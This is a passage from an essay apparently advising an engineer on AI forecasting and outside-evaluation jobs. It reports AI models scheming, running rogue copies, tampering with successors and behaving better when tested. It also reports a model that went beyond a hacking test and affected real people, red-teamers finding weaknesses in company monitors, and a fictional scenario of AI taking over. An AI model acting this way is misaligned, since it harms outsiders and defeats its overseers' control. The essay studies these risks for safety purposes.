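According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI commissioned 300 problems, owns them, and has the solutions to all but 50. Epoch was still finalising those 50 when it wrote the clarification, after OpenAI had announced its score. The contract required Epoch to get OpenAI's permission before publicly revealing OpenAI's involvement, but this explains only part of the secrecy, because Epoch could have told contributors that an AI company was paying.

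The harm was that OpenAI could advertise a record on an apparently independent test without readers knowing that it owned the questions and could see most of the answers. None of this shows that OpenAI trained o3 on the problems.

Epoch replies that a benchmark this large is expensive, that it approached several possible funders, and that working with industry makes the results more useful. It kept the right to test any company's model and publish the scores, and it promised to disclose future sponsorship from the outset. Those are real safeguards, but Epoch can't share the questions and answers with anyone else without written permission from OpenAI, its sponsor, so OpenAI still has an advantage over rivals and outside researchers.

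### From Epoch to Mechanize

In April 2025 Besiroglu announced that he was leaving Epoch to lead Mechanize, a startup that aims to automate all work. He founded it with Epoch researcher Ege Erdil and former Epoch researcher Matthew Barnett. Dyos (2025), in *A tech founder is getting skewered online*, reports that the company cited the roughly $60 trillion a year that workers earn worldwide as its potential market. The head of PauseAI US, which campaigns to halt AI development, called Besiroglu a traitor.

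Besiroglu wants full automation to happen "as fast as possible", according to Tech Newsday's *San Francisco Firm Says It Out Loud* (2025). Mechanize began with software engineering. If AI companies can automate that, they can also speed up their own research.

The announcement shows that forecasting jobs build career capital that people can later use for capabilities work. People who study what drives AI progress learn things that help them start an AI company, and working at a respected nonprofit gives them contacts and a reputation. The announcement doesn't show that Epoch's research had been feeding directly into frontier AI work, though one critic took it as near-confirmation of that.

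The founders defend their aim by arguing that automation would bring enormous growth and better living standards, so they wouldn't agree that their move backfired. Erdil has also argued that transformative AI is decades away, which makes speeding it up look less dangerous. A forecasting institute can't stop its staff from changing their goals or reaching different conclusions about risk. The engineer can only ask where former employees have gone, and decide what she would do if the data convinced her she had been too worried.

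### *Situational Awareness* and *AI 2027*

Vivid forecasts reach people who would not read data on chip sales. Aschenbrenner argued that the United States had to stay well ahead of China, partly because a comfortable lead would give it time to make AI safe. If readers accept his timeline and the rivalry with China but forget that the lead was partly meant to allow time for safety, they have a reason to race to build AI.

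*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, tells a story in which racing to develop AI ends badly. Its lead author was Daniel Kokotajlo. He and Oprea had earlier argued that well-meant projects can do extreme harm. In the story, AI nearly automates programming by early 2027, and China steals the leading American company's model, which intensifies the race. Over about a year, AI systems then improve themselves until they far surpass people. Officials and executives see signs that the systems have goals of their own and must decide whether to slow down. If they race on, AI kills almost everyone in 2030. In a second ending, they slow down and humanity narrowly survives.

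Co-author Eli Lifland said in AXRP's podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the team included two endings partly so that readers wouldn't think it was too confident in the first. He said the team also tried to write a slowdown that would work even if a few months weren't enough to solve alignment, but couldn't make the politics realistic. That is useful to know, but a politician could conclude from it that slowing down is hopeless. The group has since published *AI 2040: Plan A*, in which governments act as the group hopes they will.

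The date in the title of *AI 2027* caused a different problem. Lifland said that some people fixated on exactly 2027, or were annoyed if it wasn't the median forecast. When the scenario came out, Kokotajlo's median estimate for artificial general intelligence was 2028, and Lifland expected superhuman programming ability only in 2030. They considered 2027 one of the most likely single years, which is compatible with a later median because the later possible dates are spread over decades.

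The estimates then moved in both directions. In the interview, Kokotajlo's median for artificial general intelligence had slipped to about 2030. Newspapers reported the delay, and *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* responded that the articles contained substantial errors. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that by April 2026 Kokotajlo had moved his estimate for a related milestone, the *automated coder*, earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028. This is the point at which a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software.

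People should change their forecasts when the evidence changes, but readers who remember only a scenario's title may think the original forecast was wrong and the revision is an excuse. If they then dismiss later warnings, the scenario will have backfired even if its main argument was right. Leaving the year out of the title could have prevented some of this, though fewer people might then have read the scenario.

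Lifland accepted some of titotal's criticisms of his team's timelines model and changed it, but rejected the claim that such modelling has little value.

### What companies already know

The main defence of publishing data on AI progress is that AI companies already have it. They know how much computing power they use and can test their models before anyone else. METR usually needs at least a week or two to test a model, and publishes horizons only for models that are already public. METR could analyse OpenAI's pretraining record only after OpenAI released it. Outsiders often have to guess. *AI 2027*, for example, couldn't determine whether any company had done a much larger training run in 2025 than the one for GPT-4.5.

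This defence is fairly good for a company's own models. It is weaker for rivals' work, and weaker still for investors, who don't see inside any of the companies. It fails for FrontierMath, because OpenAI paid for something it didn't have.

The objection that forecasts speed up AI can also rule out forecasts that reduce risk overall. Suppose a forecast persuades investors to spend 1% more on AI for a year. If progress rises with the square root of spending, transformative AI arrives almost two days sooner. If each lost month adds 0.1 percentage points of risk, this raises the risk of catastrophe by about 60 in a million. Suppose the forecast also has a 1% chance of persuading a government to adopt a rule that cuts the risk by one percentage point. That lowers the expected risk by 100 in a million, which is more than the forecast added.

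If investors already knew most of what was in the forecast, they might spend only 0.1% more, and the harm would fall to 6 in a million. But if officials also knew most of it, the chance of a new rule might fall to 0.05%, and the benefit would be only 5 in a million. The defence therefore works only if governments or the public learn more from the forecast than investors and companies do.

The public probably has more to learn. In the Forecasting Research Institute's spring 2026 survey, the median superforecaster expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% reliability by 2028, the median expert by 2030, and the median member of the public by 2037. But the public doesn't seem to be learning much. Over nine months, superforecasters raised their estimate of AI's impact by 0.39 points on a ten-level scale, experts by 0.20, and the public by 0.07. Publishing a forecast isn't enough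 to change this if only people who already follow AI read it.

### How accurate the forecasts have been

Forecasts can mislead a government that listens to them. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 superforecasters and experts about threats to humanity, and by 2025 it could check 38 of its 172 questions. Four of those 38 concerned AI test results, and *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, while experts had given them 24.6%. AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which superforecasters had thought only 2.3% likely.

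Forecasts made closer to the event were more accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares 421 people's predictions with what had happened by the end of 2025.

| Measure | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research tasks (1 is a human expert's score) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, fixing software problems | 88% | 80.9% |
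| Cybench, hacking challenges | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, using a computer | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's biggest problem | 2% | 0.6% |

The forecasters were mostly close on the benchmarks but far off on revenue and public concern. Part of the revenue error came from the survey, which gave a starting figure of $4.7 billion when the true one was about $6.4 billion. But even tripling the correct figure would have given only $19.2 billion. These errors matter for policy because officials care more about AI's effects on the economy and public opinion than about its test scores.

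Forecasts for 2026 soon looked too low. In a survey in April and May, the median expert predicted that the longest 80% time horizon would reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. METR announced a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes on 8 May, before the survey closed. In January, a METR researcher predicted a 50% horizon of 24 hours by December, but wrote weeks later in Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026) that more than 100 hours seemed more likely.

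*AI 2027* erred in the other direction. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), the forecasters' own assessment, found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead of the prediction, at about $20 billion instead of $18 billion, but the best score on SWE-bench Verified in mid-2025 was 74.5% instead of 85%. A few months later, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) raised the overall figure to between 70% and 90%. That figure excluded some older predictions, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores, so part of the improvement may come from leaving out a miss. The forecasters also concede that China hadn't merged its AI projects as predicted, and that their biggest error was overestimating how much the public would care about AI.

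AI progressed faster than the most careful forecasters expected in 2022, but somewhat slower than in the most dramatic scenario of 2025. Forecasters' records on such questions are little help in deciding whose warnings to trust, because the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between people's short-term accuracy and their estimates of long-term risks.

### Whether forecasts change decisions

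The best evidence that forecasts change decisions comes from career choices. Lifland said that many of the people now entering AI safety because of *AI 2027* probably understand the danger better than if they had entered for another reason. 80,000 Hours has narrowed its job board, partly because the board's manager thinks transformative AI could arrive within five years. If these people choose badly, or if the forecast dates are wrong, the forecast will have led them away from useful work.

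Governments or companies that acted differently because of a forecast are much harder to find. US Vice-President JD Vance said in a May 2025 interview that he had read *AI 2027*, but no policy obviously followed from it. METR gives priority to measurements that people use to assess the risks of AI systems acting on their own, which at least connects the work to decisions about particular models. The group behind *AI 2027* can now use its forecasting model to estimate how limits on computing power would affect the speed of AI development, which could help officials design a slowdown if they decide on one.

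Forecasting's influence is difficult to detect because officials and investors rarely say which chart changed their minds. Someone who credits forecasting with undocumented influence on good decisions should also count its undocumented influence on investments against it.

### Choosing a forecasting job

The engineer should first ask who would use her estimates. An analysis of which shortage will hold back AI next, and how to get around it, is most useful to people who build or finance AI, while a regulator benefits most from an estimate of how soon its rules must be ready. She should prefer to work on the regulator's estimate even if the institute would publish both, particularly if an official who can act on it has asked for it.

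She should also find out who funds the institute. She need not refuse a role just because an AI company funds it, but she should be able to tell contributors and readers about the funding from the start. If the sponsor can delay publication, own the data or see test answers that its rivals can't, the institute has given up some of its independence.

The publication policy matters because the same project can contain both safe and risky information. METR publishes time horizons but keeps some of its tasks private, which makes it harder for developers to train on them. A good policy would also require the institute to publish its errors, state the assumptions behind its forecasts and avoid headlines that overstate the certainty of its estimates. The dates in *AI 2027* depend on the assumption that nobody deliberately slows AI down, which was made clear only in 2026.

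Finally, she should ask what she would add. In the 2022 tournament, individual forecasters did no better than simply extending existing trends, while the median of many forecasts was considerably more accurate than a typical individual's, so one more person's forecast adds little. Better data may help more, and AI can't yet replace the people who produce it. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six leading models met Epoch's standard for its own employees. METR's tests often stop because the software that runs them breaks, so a software engineer could probably do more good by fixing that software than by making forecasts.

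## Roles that check AI companies from outside

Independent evaluators assess AI companies' models and safety practices. An evaluator is the last of the engineer's four possible employers, and her work there could include fixing test software. Other people check AI companies by writing rules for them or campaigning for such rules.

80,000 Hours thinks jobs that check AI companies from outside generally have fewer downsides than jobs at the companies, which is plausible because outside assessors don't build or sell the models. But people trust an outsider's assessment more than a company's own, so an outsider's mistake can do more harm.

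### How an outside check reduces risk

METR tests AI models and reviews what companies say about the models' risks. Apollo Research looks for scheming, in which a model secretly pursues its own goals. The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) test models for their governments.

An assessor can find dangers that a company has missed. METR's *Updates*, a running list of its work, describes how one of its staff spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents and found several new weaknesses. In October 2026, a METR employee and a colleague from Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, used the same approach to find new weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring. A company that wants to be safe can fix such flaws whether or not anyone publishes them.

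If an AI company would rather ignore a problem that outsiders find, they have to tell someone who can put pressure on the company. In *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents* (2026), Painter, METR's president, told senators about the break-in at Hugging Face and similar cases, and said policymakers needed reliable information about what AI systems had actually done. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that METR's findings on how much AI has sped up Anthropic's research led some people in the field to call for new regulation.

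An assessor also has to examine a model early enough in its development. Until recently, outsiders often tested only the finished model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests couldn't have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Long before release, a model with bad goals could start running copies of itself inside the company or tamper with its successor. Whether it succeeds depends partly on the company's monitoring, which nobody can assess by testing the model alone. Models may also behave better when they detect that they are being tested.

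### When a pass does harm

If an assessor passes a dangerous model, the company and the public may take fewer precautions than they would have taken without a test.

Suppose one new model in ten is dangerous, and the company's precautions prevent half the disasters that dangerous models would otherwise cause. Without an outside test, 5% of new models lead to disaster. Now suppose an assessor catches 60% of the dangerous models, and the company holds those back. The disaster rate falls to 2% if the company keeps up its precautions, but only to 4% if it treats a pass as a reason to drop them all. If the assessor catches just 30% and the company drops its precautions, the rate rises from 5% to 7%.

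A company that relaxes completely is an extreme case. If a company's precautions weaken only from preventing 50% of disasters to preventing 40%, the test still reduces disasters overall as long as it catches more than about 17% of dangerous models. So a mediocre test usually helps, unless people rely on it heavily.

People sometimes rely on outside assessments more than they should. METR has had to explain that it doesn't have official oversight of AI companies and couldn't necessarily warn the public about anything alarming. An assessor can reduce this overreliance by stating what it didn't examine, but few people who hear that a model passed will read those caveats.

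### Access on the company's terms

A company can make an assessor's conclusions less reliable by choosing what the assessor sees and publishes. METR is unusually frank about this in its account of an early 2026 pilot, in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it their most capable internal models and a lot of private information. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* concluded that AI agents inside the companies could plausibly have started small "rogue deployments", groups of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but couldn't have made them hard to shut down.

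None of the four companies had the right to approve the report, but each could remove or anonymise private details and could leave the pilot silently before approving the release of its information. METR stands by its conclusions but says that its need for good relations with companies affected its judgement. It pushed back on relatively few redactions, avoided inviting comparisons between companies, and sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor very relevant. One reader replied that METR needs the relationship more than the companies need the evaluation.

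In September 2026 Amodei promised that Anthropic would give outside evaluators continuing, "employee-like" access, and compared them to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Altman then made a similar promise for OpenAI, but the arrangements that followed were quite different.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had started work with employee-like access. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that the company can't veto what the six METR staff publish. But EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) notes that Anthropic can require them to remove some sensitive findings. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

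OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four assessors: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives detailed terms and states that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a longer project on whether models try to subvert the methods people use to control them.

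| Arrangement | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people with employee-like access, company equipment and internal tools | Anthropic can't veto a report but can require some redactions |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months, within an agreed scope | Apollo can explain the conditions and limits of its work |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks with a handful of models and selected internal evaluations; OpenAI decides on requests for more | Transluce has editorial control, but OpenAI can request redactions, and Transluce can't publish results about internal-only models |

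The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is probably the most serious restriction. Transluce will examine at least one such model, and Apollo argues for working inside companies on the grounds that some of the worst risks arise before release. Transluce will give its full findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so someone with authority over the company will see them. It will also publish what access it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

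Conversations with staff matter too, because employees know which questions an outsider has failed to ask. If an OpenAI employee who isn't on a pre-approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team has to involve OpenAI before any substantive discussion. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI answered that assessors can ask to speak to more people, that no standards for such work exist yet, and that it expects the relationships to deepen. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the programme because nobody forced OpenAI to start it, but says it doesn't meet Altman's promise.

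Anthropic's arrangement looks better on paper, but both arrangements depend on the company's consent. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not one, because it has too few staff, close personal ties to the company, and no authority that Anthropic can't take away. A bank, by contrast, can't ask its supervisors to leave when it dislikes their findings. These limits are a good reason not to call METR a regulator, but a weaker reason to refuse a job there. An assessor without authority can still find flaws and publish them, and a company that expelled its assessors would have to explain why.

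### METR's October 2026 review

METR's review of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report gives some evidence about whether METR will criticise a company that controls its access. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that its models are unlikely to cause catastrophic harm by pursuing bad goals. It claims, among other things, that the models probably can't do much in secret, that they are very unlikely to have severe undetected misalignment across many situations, and that safeguards would probably limit the harm from other kinds of misalignment.

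Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* before the new access began. They worked only from the internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have redacted or vetoed their review.

Their best guess was that Anthropic was right and the risk was low. They based this mainly on the models' limited abilities and gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that the company's methods would detect an increase in risk. Their agreement is therefore a poor guide to later models, which Anthropic is working to make more capable.

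Anthropic removed nothing from the review, and Jurkovic and colleagues say they changed none of their conclusions before publication. But the internal report contained examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, and these made METR think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Readers learned of this doubt but couldn't check the examples behind it.

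The review shows that METR will criticise Anthropic harshly even when Anthropic has a veto. But METR agreed with Anthropic's main conclusion, which gave Anthropic much less reason to block the review, so it isn't evidence of what would have happened if METR had called the risk high. Vetoed reviews also never appear, so readers can't tell from the published ones how often companies use a veto.

Earlier reviews were similar. In March, METR (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned actions by Claude Opus 4.6 was very low, though not negligible, but thought several of Anthropic's supporting claims were weak. It said it would have been less confident if the model hadn't already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. In May, METR (2026) said that Anthropic's report on the risk of AI automating AI research didn't adequately support its conclusion. METR expected Anthropic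 to revise the public version, so the criticism seems to have had some effect.

In November METR reviewed the equivalent section of the August report in *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It again agreed that the risk of catastrophe had been low, but thought Anthropic's models might already have crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. By then METR had seen far more private information, including the evidence on research speed that Anthropic mostly redacted. It could say that the redactions mattered to its conclusions, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Anthropic said it was removing information that could help other developers move faster.

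Under the rule against speeding up AI, a company can have a legitimate reason to redact an outside assessor's report, though that reason is also convenient for a company with competitors. Better access can leave the public with less of the evidence, because the assessor learns more that would be dangerous to publish or valuable to competitors. The number of redactions is therefore a bad measure of an assessor's independence. It would be more useful for a second outside group to see the full evidence and say whether it agrees with the assessor.

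### Money, friends and future jobs

Evaluators have tried to avoid taking money from the companies they assess. METR (2026) received no payment for its September assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1, though Anthropic could review and edit the summary. Transluce isn't taking payment from OpenAI, which will cover only computing and facilities costs. METR also says it raised about $71 million in commitments in six months, so it could survive without any one company's business.

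METR couldn't do the same work without the AI companies' cooperation. It has also disclosed that some of its employees have strong social ties to AI company staff, and that it works in a shared building where some of those staff also have desks. Gyges points out that an accountant who had lived with or dated people at a client would generally be considered to have a conflict of interest. Applying that standard in AI safety might exclude many of the most qualified assessors because the field is so small. METR could at least keep people with close ties to a company off the team that assesses it.

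An assessor may also hope to work for the company one day. Research on credit ratings suggests that this can make assessments either more lenient or more accurate. *Revolving Doors on Wall Street* (Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia, 2016) found that analysts who moved to companies they had rated gave those companies more generous ratings shortly before they left. But *The Job Rating Game* (Kempf, 2020) found that analysts whom investment banks later hired had generally been more accurate than their colleagues, perhaps because the banks wanted people who did good work. The risk of leniency is probably greatest when an assessor wants to join the company she is assessing. OpenAI's rules for assessors cover conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods, which are meant to reduce that risk.

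### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat provides the best evidence that how auditors are hired and paid affects what they report. The state required many industrial plants to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, so an auditor who reported a violation risked losing a customer.

Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state's pollution regulator to test a different system. They took 473 plants and randomly put about half of them under new rules for two years:

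- The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random.
- Auditors received a fixed fee from a central fund.
- Technical staff went back to some plants and repeated the auditor's measurements.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their reports were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, a common air pollutant. Independent measurements showed that 59% actually did. Auditors under the new rules were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a reading met the standard. Plants responded by cutting emissions by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. Auditors who worked under both systems at once reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement didn't depend on finding more honest people.

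This is strong evidence that good people can produce bad audits. It is less clear which change mattered most, because the plants got all the new rules at once.

Several differences make it hard to apply the result to AI. Anyone with the right equipment can recheck a particulate reading, but there is no agreed way to test whether a model has hidden goals. Gujarat had hundreds of plants and many auditors, while only a handful of groups can assess a frontier AI company. One of them, METR, is already working inside both Anthropic and OpenAI. METR's assessments don't depend on fees from the companies, so it lacks the old auditors' most obvious motive for leniency. It does depend on the companies for access, which could have a similar effect, but the experiment didn't test that.

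The regulator's power to punish plants also mattered. In a later experiment, reported in *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), Duflo and colleagues had the same regulator inspect some plants about twice as often. Average pollution barely changed. The extra inspections mostly found violations too small to bring a serious penalty, and the regulator's staff had already been good at finding the worst polluters. More assessments of AI companies might achieve as little if nobody acts on the results.

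Independent selection of assessors and repeat measurements seem the easiest parts of the Gujarat reform to copy. A public body could choose which assessor goes to which company, and a second team could repeat part of the assessment without seeing the first team's results. The engineer's software skills would help, because the two teams can compare results only if their tests run the same way.

### Tests that do damage

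Assessors can also cause harm while testing a model. In 2026 the UK AI Security Institute gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise in which the model had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The institute had deliberately left the model connected to the internet, as was its normal practice at the time, and Anthropic's usual cybersecurity safeguards were off. *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and took actions that affected real people and organisations.

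This test backfired because it harmed people outside the exercise, whom it was meant to protect. It also showed how the model behaves when it can reach the real world, which an offline test might have missed. The institute published a report and no longer gives models internet access by default in its hacking tests. Building isolated test environments may be the least glamorous job for an engineer at an evaluator and one of the safest ways to reduce risk there.

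Outside assessors also give attackers another place to steal AI companies' secrets. METR reported two security incidents in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key that gave access to public models. In the other, attackers systematically probed METR's publicly accessible systems. METR believes they got nothing sensitive. But an evaluator with employee-like access to several companies will hold some of each company's secrets, so it needs security strong enough to protect them.

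### Government institutes

Government assessors don't depend on a company's goodwill to keep operating, and they can report their findings directly to ministers. But they have to accept whatever mandate the government gives them.

The United States set up its AI Safety Institute in late 2023, under President Biden, to test advanced models and develop safety standards. In June 2025 President Trump's commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He said people had used censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security" for far too long. The center still tests models for dangerous abilities, such as hacking and helping with biological weapons. But its tasks now include assessing foreign AI systems and guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary" foreign regulation of American technology.

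Someone who joined in 2024 to make American companies more careful could therefore have spent 2025 helping them resist other countries' rules. In September 2025 CAISI reported that models from the Chinese company DeepSeek were behind American ones in performance, cost and security. The security findings were useful to anyone considering those models, but a report that ranks national industries can also encourage a race between them, even if its numbers are all correct.

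Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute in February 2025 and stopped working on bias and freedom of speech. It still tests for loss of control, so specialists in catastrophic risk lost little from the change and may have gained colleagues. Policy can also shift back toward outside oversight. By autumn 2026, AI companies had signed a White House accord promising to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

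If the engineer does 5 units of good a year under one mandate and 3 units of harm a year under the next, she does 5 units of good overall by leaving when the mandate changes after her first year. If she stays for four years in total, she does 4 units of net harm. But if a less careful person would replace her and do 6 units of harm a year, staying is better unless she could do more good somewhere else. A government job is therefore safest for someone who would notice the change and has other options.

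### How rules can backfire

The most reckless company can refuse voluntary checks. Rules apply to every company, so a rule can do more good than any assessor, or more harm if it is a bad one.

A rule can reduce one danger while increasing another that its supporters hadn't considered. After the Fukushima nuclear accident in 2011, Germany quickly shut about half its nuclear capacity and began phasing out the rest, which campaigners had wanted in order to make people safer. *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out* (Jarvis, Deschênes and Jha, 2019) estimated that coal power replaced most of the lost output, and that the extra air pollution killed about 1,100 people a year. An AI rule could backfire in the same way if it pushed development to careless companies or countries, or ended safety research along with the models it restricted.

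Lawmakers can also choose the wrong target. California's SB 1047, a 2024 AI safety bill, covered models that used more than a set amount of computing power and cost over $100 million to train. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, partly because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. Critics disputed his motives, but progress soon came from later stages of training, so a threshold written in 2024 could have become outdated. Technical experts who help draft a law can write it so that regulators can update such thresholds, though this also gives companies more chances to lobby.

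A weak national law can do harm by replacing stronger state ones. In 2026, a draft federal bill that Anthropic had shared with Congress leaked. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, judged it stronger than a rival proposal in some ways and weaker in others. He did not find it clearly better than passing nothing, because it would have overridden so much state law. Nathan Calvin, a critic of Anthropic, said the wording seemed intended to stop states from blocking dangerous AI systems, and that the bill set an enormously high bar for federal officials who wanted to block one.

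Amodei accepted that Anthropic could have handled the draft better, but defended its wider record. He said that when supporting regulation was politically risky, the company had argued for a stronger version of SB 53, the AI safety law California passed in 2025. Both accounts could be true, and they suggest that someone who takes a policy job should compare a bill with what the law would be without it, including the state laws the bill would cancel.

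### The three proposals in Congress

By December 2026, members of Congress had made three major proposals to regulate frontier AI, none of which has passed. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. They avoid the main problem with Anthropic's draft because they would not override stronger state laws.

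| Proposal | What is distinctive about it | How it could backfire |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Lori Trahan) | Sets no binding federal safety standards | People relax because a regulator exists |
| MONITOR Act (Adam Schiff) | Requires approval before release of an advanced model | Companies keep their riskiest models for internal use |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Puts government evaluators inside companies, makes developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, and lets the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow | Most measures take 18 months to start, and a hostile government could misuse them |

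The risks in the last column are possibilities, and good drafting could reduce all of them. For example, the MONITOR Act's approval rule would do little about a model that speeds up a company's own research, unless other parts of the law covered internal use. The evaluators in the SAFE AI Act would address Gyges's complaint, because a company couldn't make them leave. But if AI's time horizon keeps doubling every 131 days, as METR estimates it has since 2023, it will grow about 18-fold in the 18 months before most of the SAFE AI Act takes effect.

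All three would give the government more power. That is partly their purpose, since a regulator that can't block anything is easy to ignore. But the government has already forced Anthropic, without clear legal authority, to disable a model, and Anthropic has clashed with the Department of War. A president with the power to block "dangerous" models could use it against a company that had refused to help with surveillance. Written criteria, published reasons and a right of appeal to the courts would make this harder. People who draft AI laws should treat those protections as part of the safety case, because a small group using AI to seize power is one of the catastrophes the laws are supposed to prevent.

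### Polarisation and backlash

Campaigners can make good rules less likely if their cause becomes attached to one political party. In an experiment reported in *Party Over Policy* (Cohen, 2003), students read about either a generous or a harsh welfare policy. When the description didn't mention a party, liberals preferred the generous policy and conservatives the harsh one. When it said which party supported the policy, students mostly followed their party, even if they would otherwise have disliked the policy.

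*Elite Influence on Public Opinion in an Informed Electorate* (Bullock, 2011) found, more encouragingly, that when people received a fuller description of a policy, its content influenced them at least as much as the parties' positions did. Neither experiment was about AI, but together they suggest that party labels are most dangerous when voters know little about a proposal, as is probably the case with most AI bills.

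American opinion on AI isn't very partisan so far. AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) reports that 64% of adults hold that view, including majorities of both parties, while 8% think development is too slow. In the November 2026 elections, candidates from both parties campaigned on job losses, electricity bills and children's use of chatbots.

Congress is more divided than the public. Trahan and Schiff are both Democrats, and the SAFE AI Act has one Republican backer. Democrats won both houses and take control in January 2027. Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) says this made strong AI legislation much more likely, but any bill will still need President Trump's signature or enough Republican votes to override a veto. A campaign that pleased Democrats but alienated Republicans could therefore fail to produce a law.

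Angry protest may also backfire. *The Activist's Dilemma* (Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff, 2020) found that extreme tactics such as blocking roads reduced public support for the movements that used them. However, *Radical Flanks of Social Movements Can Increase Support for Moderate Factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) found that a group with radical tactics could make a moderate group in the same movement look more reasonable. Militant AI protesters might therefore damage their own organisation while helping a think tank that asks for less. Both papers report experiments on how people react to descriptions of protest, so they are weak evidence about the effects of years of real campaigning.

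Campaigns also provoke opposition from the industry. In August 2025 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and others launched Leading the Future, a political fund with more than $100 million to oppose what they saw as excessive regulation. Its first target was Alex Bores, who had sponsored an AI safety bill in New York. Companies and their allies also pressed Congress to stop states from regulating AI, arguing that 50 sets of rules would slow American companies down. The Senate rejected a ten-year ban on state rules 99 to 1 in July 2025, but that December Trump ordered federal officials to challenge state AI laws in court.

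So far the backlash hasn't clearly outweighed what campaigners gained. Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024 and signed the narrower SB 53 a year later. Transformer judged that the industry's campaign groups did poorly in the 2026 elections and that groups favouring safety did well, though AI didn't seem to be the deciding issue in many races. One election is weak evidence, because Democrats had a very good year for reasons mostly unrelated to AI. The industry could also spend much more next time.

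AI policy is still one of the more fragile fields, and a newcomer can reduce the risk of doing harm by working for an organisation that talks to both Democrats and Republicans. An engineer might do better as a technical adviser than as a campaigner. Congressional staff often need to know whether a definition in a draft bill would cover the systems they have in mind, and an accurate answer is useful to legislators in either party.

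### The risk of having no checks

If careful people avoid all this work, others will still do it. Without outside assessors, companies would judge their own models, under the commercial pressure that made Anthropic's promise to pause so hard to keep. METR's criticisms of Anthropic's reports show that a company's reasoning can be weak even when its conclusion seems right, which outsiders could not have learned from the company's own summary.

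If careful people had stayed out of federal policy in 2026, Congress might still have received Anthropic's draft legislation, and other companies would have sent theirs. Legislators may also act in a hurry after a disaster, when there is little time to protect civil liberties or fix a bad definition, and work done beforehand gives them a better bill to pass.

This reply justifies having some checks, but not every check. An evaluator that can't publish bad news may be worse than none if people trust it, and a weak law that overrides strong ones may be worse than waiting. The engineer should ask the evaluator for its contracts with AI companies, or at least the terms on access, vetoes and redactions. She should also ask when it last published a conclusion that a company disliked. METR could point to its October review. An evaluator with no such example may be new, but she would then be relying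 on its good intentions, much as the public relies on those of AI companies.

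## Staying able to leave

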